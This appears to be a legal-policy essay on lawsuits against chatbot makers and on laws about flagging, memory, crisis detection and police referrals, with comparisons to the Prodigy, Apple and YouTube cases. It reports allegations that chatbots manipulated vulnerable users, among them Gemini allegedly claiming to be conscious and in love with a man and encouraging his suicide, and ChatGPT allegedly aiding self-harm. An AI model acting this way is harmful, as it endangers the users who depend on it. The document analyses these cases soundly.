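The order concerns public access to evidence and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. It may still alarm other companies, since British Columbia says the full record contains more than 29,000 messages over more than 4,000 pages. But these are provider logs, which OpenAI would have held whether or not its software had flagged anything. Reviewing logs less would not reduce this kind of exposure, so a company worried about it would have to keep fewer logs.

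Corley also wrote that "a central issue" in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. That issue would exist even if OpenAI had never noticed the account.

### An account restored after a day

The firm of Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge victims, also represents a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe. Her case involves a flag, followed by a ban that was later reversed. The details come from Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), which gives one side's account but cites OpenAI's emails as exhibits.

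After months of heavy ChatGPT use, Doe's former boyfriend came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that a powerful industry was after him. Around August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company upheld its decision after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored the account and apologized for the inconvenience. Doe learned of this because he copied her on his emails to the company.

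He went on using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In November, Doe sent OpenAI a formal notice that named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. The next day the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. The threats grew worse, and in January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him mentally incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but in April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there.

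Doe sued that month and asked the court to order OpenAI to block his access, hand over his chat logs, and warn the police and any other likely victims. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but, according to her lawyers, would not commit to the warnings.

The filing does not show who reviewed the account in August or why OpenAI restored it, and Doe's lawyers asked for the internal records. One innocent explanation is that an employee looked into the weapons flag, decided it was a mistake, and never considered whether the user was dangerous in some other way.

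Doe has two advantages over the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. She was an identifiable victim who had told OpenAI about the danger herself, and OpenAI took an active step by giving the man his account back. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a person they know to be a reckless driver. Such a claim depends heavily on what the lender knew, and the August flag helps show what OpenAI knew.

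In the passages that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, her lawyers plead that OpenAI "knew or should have known", so they do not rely on actual knowledge alone. If a court accepts "should have known" as enough, a company could not avoid liability just by having no flag on file.

They also use OpenAI's safety measures against it, arguing that the company already suspends accounts and stores chat logs, so doing what Doe asks would add no burden. They cite O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government as proof that OpenAI had publicly promised to refer such cases to the police. Other companies may hesitate to put such promises in writing.

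### Flags that only software may have seen

In the Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas cases, software allegedly raised the flags, and each dispute is mostly about what the chatbot did next.

Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* reports their claim that ChatGPT still never ended a session or started an emergency procedure that he could not easily get around. OpenAI blames "misuse" and says its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid them to use ChatGPT for self-harm or to bypass its protections.

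Gavalas died by suicide in October 2025, at 36. According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, his father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, sent him on imaginary missions and finally encouraged his death. The father reportedly also alleges that Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line, according to Slovenske novice's *Ameriška družina toži Google zaradi napeljevanja sina k samomoru*.

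Google's reply could help either side. Referring someone to a crisis line is a sensible precaution, but it also suggests that the software had detected a crisis, and a jury might then ask why the conversation continued.

If no employee opened these flags, it is uncertain whether either company had actual knowledge of the danger. A company could stay ignorant by never opening its flags if none of them counted as knowledge, but counting every flag would make a large company responsible for knowing a vast number of things that no one there had read. The courts may avoid this problem in these two cases because the families are suing mainly over the chatbots' own conduct. Software that can detect a suicidal message can also change the chatbot's reply without an employee reading anything.

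### What judges have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot company owes a duty to warn. The rulings plaintiffs have won concern other matters.

In an earlier suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. That ruling is a bad sign for OpenAI's free-speech defense, though another judge could disagree. Character.AI later settled, so the case will not produce a verdict.

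In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI to continue. It concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The judge decided only that a similar case in state court was not close enough to displace the federal one, although Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) could give the impression that OpenAI had lost an argument about its responsibilities.

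### Is it the flag or the failure to act?

A company could conclude from the lawsuits that flags create liability, so it is safer to have fewer of them. It could also draw the opposite lesson, that liability comes from ignoring flags, so it should act on the ones it has.

The best evidence for the first lesson is OpenAI's defense in a lawsuit over another shooting. Victims of the April 2025 attack at Florida State University say that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has told a Florida court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI can still argue that it had no duty and could not have foreseen an attack on the school. But it cannot plausibly claim that it knew nothing about Van Rootselaar, so it lacks the extra defense that ignorance gives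 a company.

But it has not kept the company out of court. The Florida State victims sued, and in late November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

Other plaintiffs fault companies for failing to send an alert. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he did so. They accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the technical means to flag dangerous conversations, as LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports. According to her lawyers' page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a suit on behalf of a 13-year-old American girl faults Google because Gemini helped her plan her suicide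 without any alert to her parents or school. A company that stopped flagging dangerous conversations would not protect itself from complaints like these, and might make them easier to bring.

The second lesson also fits the facts of Tumbler Ridge and Doe better. In both cases, the plaintiffs are angriest about what OpenAI did after it noticed the danger. If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, the flag would have been evidence that its system worked, even if the police had then failed to prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

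Neither lesson is secure, because the lawsuits are a biased sample that leaves out almost all of monitoring's successes. If a referral to the police prevents a killing, no family sues over it, so the courts will mostly hear about cases in which a company made no referral or made one too late.

Much depends on how Corley, or a later judge, rules on duty. If OpenAI is right that it owed no warning even after its staff had read the conversations, flags are much less dangerous to companies than they look. If a court imposes a duty, the effect on monitoring will depend on whether that duty covers only flags that people have reviewed, as Lior proposed, or also dangers the company should have found.

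### Claims about design and memory

Many of the claims would survive even if a company had no monitoring, because they don't require proof that anyone at the company noticed the user. For example, the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarizes the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, which claims that the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect and safer designs were feasible. The plaintiffs' examples of safer designs include refusing to continue a conversation about self-harm and passing a crisis on to someone who could help. They also say that OpenAI should have warned users that they might come to depend on the product psychologically.

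Such claims reduce what a company can gain by avoiding knowledge. If OpenAI had not been monitoring in June 2025, the Tumbler Ridge families could not have made their argument about the reviewers, but they could still have sued over ChatGPT's replies. Without a ban, Van Rootselaar would also have kept her first account, which would probably not have helped OpenAI before a jury.

Some plaintiffs object to memory itself. The Raines allege that persistent memory stockpiled intimate details about their son and was one of several features that made him dependent on ChatGPT. Shamblin's family alleges that OpenAI was negligent partly because of how much information it accumulated about his suicidal thoughts. Doe's lawyers object more broadly to personalization, alleging that ChatGPT learns what certain users need to hear and draws them further from reality.

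These allegations complicate the case against capability avoidance, because a company that believed the Raines' claims and removed memory would be protecting users as well as reducing its legal risk. But the families seem to be complaining that the companies used stored information to keep people talking and did not use it to keep them safe. OpenAI's later safety summaries are an attempt to use it for safety. No court has yet decided whether memory made any of these users worse, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of a chatbot that agreed with them too readily.

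### How OpenAI changed its police referrals

OpenAI has responded by reporting more readily. O'Leary's letter says that the company consulted experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement, some of whom now help to assess difficult cases. It also loosened its criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing in a chat. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

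The wording of the official threshold has changed only slightly. In 2025 the company looked for "credible and imminent planning". It now looks for an "imminent and credible risk", which can exist even if no one has typed out a plan. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are.

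The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are unlikely to have caused these changes. The letter is dated February 26, 2026, two months before the first of those suits, and according to the letter, some of the work had started several months earlier. The Raine case was already under way, but public anger and a meeting with four Canadian ministers probably mattered more in February.

A company that admits it would now report the account could seem to be helping the plaintiffs. But American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so a company can improve its monitoring after a disaster fairly safely. The rules don't give the same protection to warnings the company recorded before the harm, which remain available to anyone who sues.

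## Do chatbot laws apply only to assistants that remember?

Judges have yet to decide whether a chatbot company must act on a danger it has noticed, but twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they might to a friend, a partner or a therapist. These laws usually forbid a company to offer such a chatbot unless it has a system for detecting suicidal messages. The duty generally applies whether or not the company knows that a particular user is in trouble, so a company can't avoid it by choosing not to check.

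Each law applies only to chatbots that fit its definition, and some of the definitions mention memory. A company might therefore avoid a law's duties by removing its assistant's memory.

### New York's definition of a companion

New York's law, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user by:

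- retaining information on earlier interactions or sessions and on the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user

The word "and" joins these items, so a system must do all of them to count as a companion. The Business Council of New York State interprets the definition the same way in its lobbying memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

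Article 47 covers an app that remembers its users, asks them each evening how they are feeling and talks with them about their lives. If the company removes persistent memory, the app probably no longer meets the definition, even if lonely people still talk to it every night. The same is true if the company keeps memory but stops the app from asking about feelings unprompted.

The company would then escape two duties in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). One is to maintain a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The other is to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. Neither duty involves alerting anyone except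 the user. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

Removing persistent memory may not take an app outside the law, because the statute refers to "prior interactions or user sessions". Nearly every chatbot personalizes its replies with what the user said earlier in the same chat, even an hour earlier. If an interaction can be shorter than a session, this arguably counts as retaining information on a prior interaction.

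Information in a provider's logs counts only if it helps to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged. A company could therefore store every conversation for years and stay outside Article 47, as long as the app never used the logs.

A company that wanted its assistant to fall outside Article 47 would probably keep memory, which can earn money, and drop the questions about feelings. The maker of a general-purpose assistant may not need to remove either, because the law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could at least argue that this exclusion covers ChatGPT.

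This makes the condition about emotional questions more worrying than the one about memory. An assistant with a duty to follow up might, for example, have to ask a user on Tuesday whether she still feels as bad as she did on Sunday. Under Article 47, asking such a question helps make the assistant a regulated companion, while an assistant that never raises the subject can stay unregulated. The added burden is small, though, because a hotline referral costs little and a company that sells its app nationwide will need one for other states.

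### California and the smart speaker

California's law, reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It does not mention stored information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes the contrast with New York's law.

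Whether an assistant without memory can sustain a relationship is debatable. A user might return every night to a character with the same name and manner, tell it what happened yesterday and feel that they have a history. A judge might still doubt that a program that retains nothing between conversations is sustaining a relationship. A company that has built memory but switches it off by default is in a weaker position, because its product can still do what the statute describes.

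Withholding memory more clearly helps the makers of smart speakers. SB 243 excludes a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant if it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. Unlike the law's main definition, which depends on a chatbot's capabilities, this exclusion depends on the device's behavior. A speaker would probably still be excluded if it remembered a shopping list, but might not be if it remembered its owner's bereavement and mentioned it a week later.

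A kitchen speaker is also one of the few assistants that could hear somebody fall. California's SB 243 gives its maker a modest reason to keep it impersonal, although the law would not require even a regulated companion chatbot to respond to a fall.

The duties resemble New York's. An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal content, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol. California enforces these duties differently, by letting anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Complying does not protect the operator from claims under other laws.

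From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying users. This will show regulators how often a company's software detected a possible crisis, which OpenAI's published count of police referrals does not show. A regulator would have reason to question a company that reported only 40 referrals from ten million users.

Part of SB 243 is an ordinary knowledge-triggered rule. Operators must remind a user to take a break every three hours only if the operator "knows" the user is a minor. A company that never asks users' ages therefore has to send fewer reminders.

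### How many state laws mention memory?

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws on companion chatbots. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several extend the protocol to other dangers, such as violence to others or eating disorders.

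At least five of the laws apply whether or not an assistant has memory. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover bots that simulate human conversation and interaction, which an assistant can do without memory, though they make exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Most of the other laws apply only if the bot has human-like features and a relationship with the user that lasts across several interactions.

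New York's and Oregon's laws depend most clearly on memory. The Canadian law firm Osler finds that both apply to systems designed to simulate a relationship by combining retained information, unsolicited emotional questions and personal dialogue. It groups Washington's law with California's as depending on a system's capabilities. So a company that removed memory to escape regulation would still have to comply in most of the twelve states.

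Some of the duties are hard to perform without memory. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number, the operator must provide an additional intervention based on clinical best practice.

The Oregon and Colorado provisions come closest of any in the US to a follow-up duty, but an assistant that forgets each conversation can notice repetition only within a single chat. If a user mentions suicide on Monday, Wednesday and Friday in three separate chats, it will treat each mention as the first and offer the same crisis line number. In Oregon, a company could argue that an assistant without memory isn't a companion under the state's definition. It couldn't argue this in Colorado, so it might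 have to keep some record of earlier crises, perhaps like OpenAI's safety summaries, or defend the view that "repeated" means repeated within one chat.

The twelve laws also vary in how much a company gains by not knowing a user's age. Most apply their extra protections for minors when the operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, so constructive knowledge is enough. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, although Georgia limits this duty to cases where the risk of exposure to sexual material justifies it. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot can engage in certain harmful interactions, even if the company never noticed any.

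### Canada's test of what a chatbot could be used for

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) proposes a broader definition. It would cover a publicly available chatbot that is "capable of being used" over multiple interactions or sessions to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including one that resembles friendship or therapeutic support. The definition would apply regardless of what the company intended or how most people used the chatbot. Smaller services would not be covered unless the government decided that they posed a significant risk.

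Osler notes that the bill does not specify who has to provide the continuity. A user could keep up a relationship with an assistant that remembers nothing by pasting a summary of the previous chat into each new one. If this counts as continuity, removing memory would not take a product outside the bill's scope. Osler also finds it unclear whether a company could avoid the bill's requirements by banning companionship in its terms of service or making it technically difficult.

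The bill is not yet law. It passed second reading on October 29, 2026, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The bill would then still need a third reading and Senate approval.

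Its crisis duties go beyond those of New York and California. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation, then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a human. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to an overview on the legal site Mondaq.

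Under another clause, nothing in the bill requires a company to search its service proactively for harmful content. This seems to conflict with the crisis duties, since a chatbot can't interrupt a suicidal conversation without detecting it. The most likely way to reconcile them is that software must assess each message as it arrives, but the company doesn't have to search stored conversations. The bill's definition of harmful content does not cover a user's own confession of suicidal thoughts, so there may be no conflict for suicide. The definition does cover some threats of violence, so a company could plausibly argue that it has no obligation to look for those.

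The bill's provision on the police is a response to cases like Tumbler Ridge. The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That threshold is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, and the Van Rootselaar account would have met it if the plaintiffs are right about what OpenAI's reviewers thought.

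But these would be guidelines, and the bill does not make them a duty to warn. Chatbot companies would also have to tell the Commission their criteria for contacting the police, "if any exist", in the words of a critical Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. A company without criteria could apparently report that it has none.

Together, these clauses leave open part of the loophole that Lior worried about. Software would have to detect a violent message and interrupt the chat, but no employee would have to read the message afterwards. If none did, a company could say that nobody there had formed a suspicion, and the guidelines on calling the police might never apply. The bill does require companies to keep all records necessary to determine whether they are complying, so the Commission could probably find out how often the software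 had interrupted a user and what followed.

### New York's limit on using what a child has said

On October 28, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, which adds an Article 48 to the same body of law. It bans twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and unprompted emotional questions. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), the law covers even chatbots not designed or marketed as companions. It applies whether or not a chatbot remembers users, but one of the twelve bans restricts memory directly.

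The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired from the minor "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". If a 15-year-old girl mentions a panic attack at eight in the morning and is still in the same chat at nine in the evening, the chatbot can no longer use what she said. If she closes the chat and opens another five minutes later, it may already have to disregard it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the statute does not define a session.

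The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports a six-month delay, which does not match the bill's text. It also quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots will no longer be able to "keep sensitive information about a minor's emotional and physical health". The statute is narrower. It bans the use of this information but requires companies to delete only the data they collect to check a user's age. So the company may keep the girl's conversation in its logs, but its assistant has to behave as though she had never mentioned the panic attack.

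Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and comes back the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law, which has no exception for safety, may forbid the chatbot to use the earlier conversation to warn the child.

The same problem affects OpenAI's safety summaries. A note that a boy talked about suicide last week is information about his mental health from a previous session. Using it to make ChatGPT answer him more carefully would seem to break the law. OpenAI's tests suggest that such notes help, so losing them could be serious.

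OpenAI might reply that the ban covers only the chatbot's features, not a separate monitoring system whose reviewers contact a parent. That argument seems reasonable for people reading logs, but it does not apply to the chatbot's own replies. A company that also operates in Oregon has a further difficulty, because Oregon law calls for a stronger response to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, while New York's may prevent the chatbot from remembering that a minor has done so.

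S9051B handles ignorance of age much better than SB 243 does. It defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, but it also requires the operator to establish by an approved method that a user is not a minor before offering the banned features. An operator that doesn't check ages must therefore treat every user as a minor, so it gains nothing by not knowing.

So if the woman with the blood thinner lives in New York and has not passed an age check, a general-purpose assistant cannot legally use in May what she told it in March, even though she is an adult and left memory on. The company would have a legal reason, unrelated to escaping a duty to warn her, to withhold that memory from its assistant.

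The two New York laws together also leave a gap in protection for children. Article 47 covers only systems that ask unprompted emotional questions, and Article 48 forbids asking minors those questions. An app made solely for children that obeyed Article 48 would therefore not count as a companion under Article 47, so New York's duty to detect suicidal thoughts would not apply to it. Article 48 forbids the app to promote or facilitate suicide but does not require it to detect that a child is considering it. An app for all ages would probably still fall under Article 47 because of how it treats adults. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this gap, but a clause saying that Article 48 does not replace Article 47 does not close it.

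One clause requires courts to hold related companies liable together if they purposely and unreasonably arrange their corporate structure to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. No similar clause covers a company that leaves out a feature to avoid a duty.

Critics also object that S9051B is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids as states* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. Because each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, a cautious company may decide the simplest way to comply is to switch off memory for anyone whose age it hasn't confirmed, losing harmless memories along with sensitive ones.

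### Europe's rules on logs

The European Union's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to records, requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their working lives. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. Developers must also collect and analyze information about how a system performs once people are using it, a process called post-market monitoring.

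A developer that learns of a serious incident must report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner if somebody has died. On its own, this rule would give developers a reason not to find out about incidents, as rules triggered by knowledge usually do. The duty to monitor removes much of that incentive, because a developer that collected no information would already be breaking the law. Canada's bill does not pair reporting and monitoring duties in this way for threats of violence.

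However, the European duties would not apply to most of the assistants in the lawsuits. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Osler notes that a system's intended purpose is central to its classification. A chatbot sold for general conversation is not high-risk merely because some of its users are suicidal.

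Sensing can change how a system is classified. The high-risk list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. A company whose companion chatbot detects distress in a user's voice could therefore have logging and monitoring duties that it would not have if the chatbot detected the same distress in typed messages. This gives the company a reason to leave out the microphone.

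In 2026, European lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the assistant need not have access to the logs. A high-risk system could keep six months of records and still start every conversation with no memory of the user, so the Act requires evidence of what a system did without requiring persistent memory. The table compares the Act's high-risk rules with the four North American measures.

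| Measure | Does its scope depend on memory? | Does it limit memory? | Does it require records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 (in force) | Yes, along with unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | No | No |
| California SB 243 (in force) | Partly: the chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship | No | A yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| New York S9051B (from January 1, 2027) | No | Yes: it bars using a minor's personal disclosures after 12 hours or in a later session, but not storing them | No |
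| Canada's Bill C-34 (in committee) | Unclear, because users might supply the continuity themselves | No | Yes, whatever is necessary to check compliance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No | No | Yes, event logs for at least six months |

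## Do companies actually avoid knowledge that would bind them?

The chatbot laws are too new to show how companies will respond. But other companies have faced a similar choice under American law for decades, about whether to look for problems in cases involving libel on message boards, abuse images in online storage, children's data and pollution. There would be convincing evidence of avoidance if a company stopped looking when the law made it risky and started again when the law made it safe.

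### Prodigy's message boards

In the early 1990s, CompuServe and Prodigy were the two leading online services in the United States. CompuServe did little to moderate its forums. Prodigy marketed itself as a service for families, so it published rules against insulting posts, ran software that screened for offensive language, and appointed "Board Leaders" who could delete messages.

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal court in New York considered a claim that a newsletter on CompuServe had libeled another business. The court compared CompuServe to a library or a newsstand and held that it could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the libel (quoted in Internet Library, a collection of internet cases). The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did.

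Prodigy fared worse in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), after a user of its financial message board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, held that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had made a "conscious choice" to control what appeared on its boards. A service that removed some bad messages could therefore be liable for those it missed, but one that removed none could be liable only if it had reason to know about them.

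Two congressmen, the Republican Christopher Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, set out to reverse this result. In *Section 230*, Cox calls the ruling's incentive "perverse" because a service could protect itself only by letting users post anything. The House approved their proposal by 420 votes to 4, and in 1996 it became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there.

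The episode illustrates a bad incentive, but there is little evidence that any company acted on it. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1998), a New York appeals court found that in January 1994 Prodigy had abandoned the editorial efforts described in *Stratton Oakmont*. That was 16 months before Justice Ain's ruling, so the ruling can't have been the reason. Prodigy told him that it couldn't feasibly read every message before posting because it received 60,000 a day. CompuServe's victory in 1991 might have influenced Prodigy, but it kept its screening software and its Board Leaders, which helped it lose *Stratton Oakmont*.

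Justice Ain had anticipated the worry that other services would give up control of their boards. He replied that customers might pay enough for a well-kept service to cover the extra liability. In terms of the earlier formula, he thought B could exceed C + L.

There was little time to find out who was right. The Digital Media Law Project records that Prodigy asked the court to reconsider and then settled in October 1995, and Section 230 became law the following February. A paper by the law firm Simpson Thacher mentions a commentator who read the two cases as a reason for chat-room operators to exercise little or no editorial control, but this doesn't show whether anyone followed that advice.

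The courts then extended the protection based on another prediction. Kenneth Zeran had asked AOL to remove hoax advertisements that gave his phone number and offered T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. At worst, he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that a service should at least be liable once someone had told it about a libel. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that under that rule, screening would give a service notice of more libels and expose it to more lawsuits, so services "would likely eschew any attempts at self-regulation". The court cited no service that had avoided screening for this reason.

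Online services moderate far more today than in 1995. But the internet has also grown enormously, and advertisers dislike appearing next to abuse, so it is hard to say how much of the change Section 230 caused. The law removed the penalty for checking what users post, but as courts have read it, it usually also protects services that don't check.

In *Lunney*, the court held that Prodigy's word filter did not amount to editorial control, because such control requires judgment and "no computer program has such a capacity". Today, a company whose software flags a dangerous conversation could likewise argue that no one exercised judgment until a person read it. That argument would be less persuasive if the software were a language model that could explain why the conversation was dangerous.

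### Apple's abandoned scanning plan

The American rule on child sexual abuse material is one of the purest examples of a duty triggered by knowledge. U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) requires an online provider to report such material as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes them to the police. But under the U.S. Code, a provider need not monitor its users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for evidence.

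Congress has since raised the penalties for providers that knowingly fail to report. The maximum fine for a first failure used to be $150,000. The U.S. Code now sets it at $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, and at $1 million for later failures. Finding material and ignoring it is now more expensive, but a provider that never looks still pays no fine, so in narrow financial terms the increases slightly strengthen the case for not looking.

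Many large companies search for abuse images anyway, commonly with PhotoDNA, a tool that compares uploaded images with a database of known ones. In 2023, according to the National Center's figures, Google made about 1.5 million reports and Apple made 267. Both companies were subject to the same rule, so the rule cannot explain why Google searched so much more than Apple, though it did allow Apple to search very little.

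In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, a system that would have checked photos against databases of known abuse images before the photos reached its iCloud storage service. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* reports that Apple delayed the plan within weeks, after researchers and privacy groups warned that governments or others could later use the same system to search for other kinds of content. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

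Victims sued Apple for $1.2 billion on behalf of a potential group of 2,680 people, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With $1.2B Lawsuit Over Abandoned CSAM Detection System* (2024). The plaintiffs argued that iCloud was defective because Apple could safely have added detection and chose not to. They also said internal text messages proved that Apple knew people were likely to use its products to share abuse images.

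Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on July 13, 2026. Goldman (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*. A tool that detects abuse images has to review what users upload, and deciding whether to review uploads is a publisher's decision, which Section 230 protects. Apple's general knowledge of the problem made no difference. Apple also had not broken the reporting rule, because it had never identified the images it would have had to report.

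So not looking worked for Apple, at least in this court. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Sheds Suit Over Child Sex Abuse Material on iCloud System* (2025) reports that a judge in the same district had dismissed a similar class action the previous autumn. The victims could still appeal, and a separate suit against Apple by West Virginia's attorney general was continuing in July, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

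The sequence of events suggests that Apple didn't drop the plan in order to avoid knowledge. A company trying to stay ignorant would hardly have built a detection system, announced it and volunteered for a large number of reporting duties. Apple retreated after an outcry about privacy, and it has an obvious commercial interest in its reputation for privacy. The legal advantage may have made the retreat easier, but the retreat can be explained without it.

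Judge Wise was plainly unhappy with the result. She wrote that if lawmakers want companies to act, they "must require it under the law", and she conceded that millions of people would lose some privacy as a result. Goldman thinks she underrated that loss, because forcing Apple to scan private files would give hostile governments a new way to watch people. A scanning requirement would also face constitutional objections in the United States, so Congress could not simply reverse the rule and see what companies did.

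### The button that YouTube removed

The clearest written evidence of a company avoiding knowledge that would bind it comes from copyright law. American law protects websites from liability for pirated material that users upload, but a site can lose this safe harbor if it knows about particular infringements, or about facts that make them apparent, and leaves the material up.

In September 2005, YouTube's founders added a button that let any user flag a video as copyrighted. About two weeks later, one of them, Chad Hurley, asked the others to remove it. If they didn't, he wrote, "we could be held liable for being served a notice". Without the button, he added, copyright holders would have to notify YouTube themselves. The media company Viacom later sued YouTube and quoted the email in a brief as proof of willful blindness. Viacom also pointed out that YouTube continued to use flags from ordinary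 users to find pornography.

YouTube replied that the button had never worked. Users flagged only 53 videos in two weeks, including clips of a parakeet, two hamsters and a cat chasing a ball. Ordinary users could not know who owned a video or whether the owner had approved the upload. YouTube therefore replaced the button with one that let copyright holders send formal notices, and it asked why founders who wanted piracy would have built a flagging tool.

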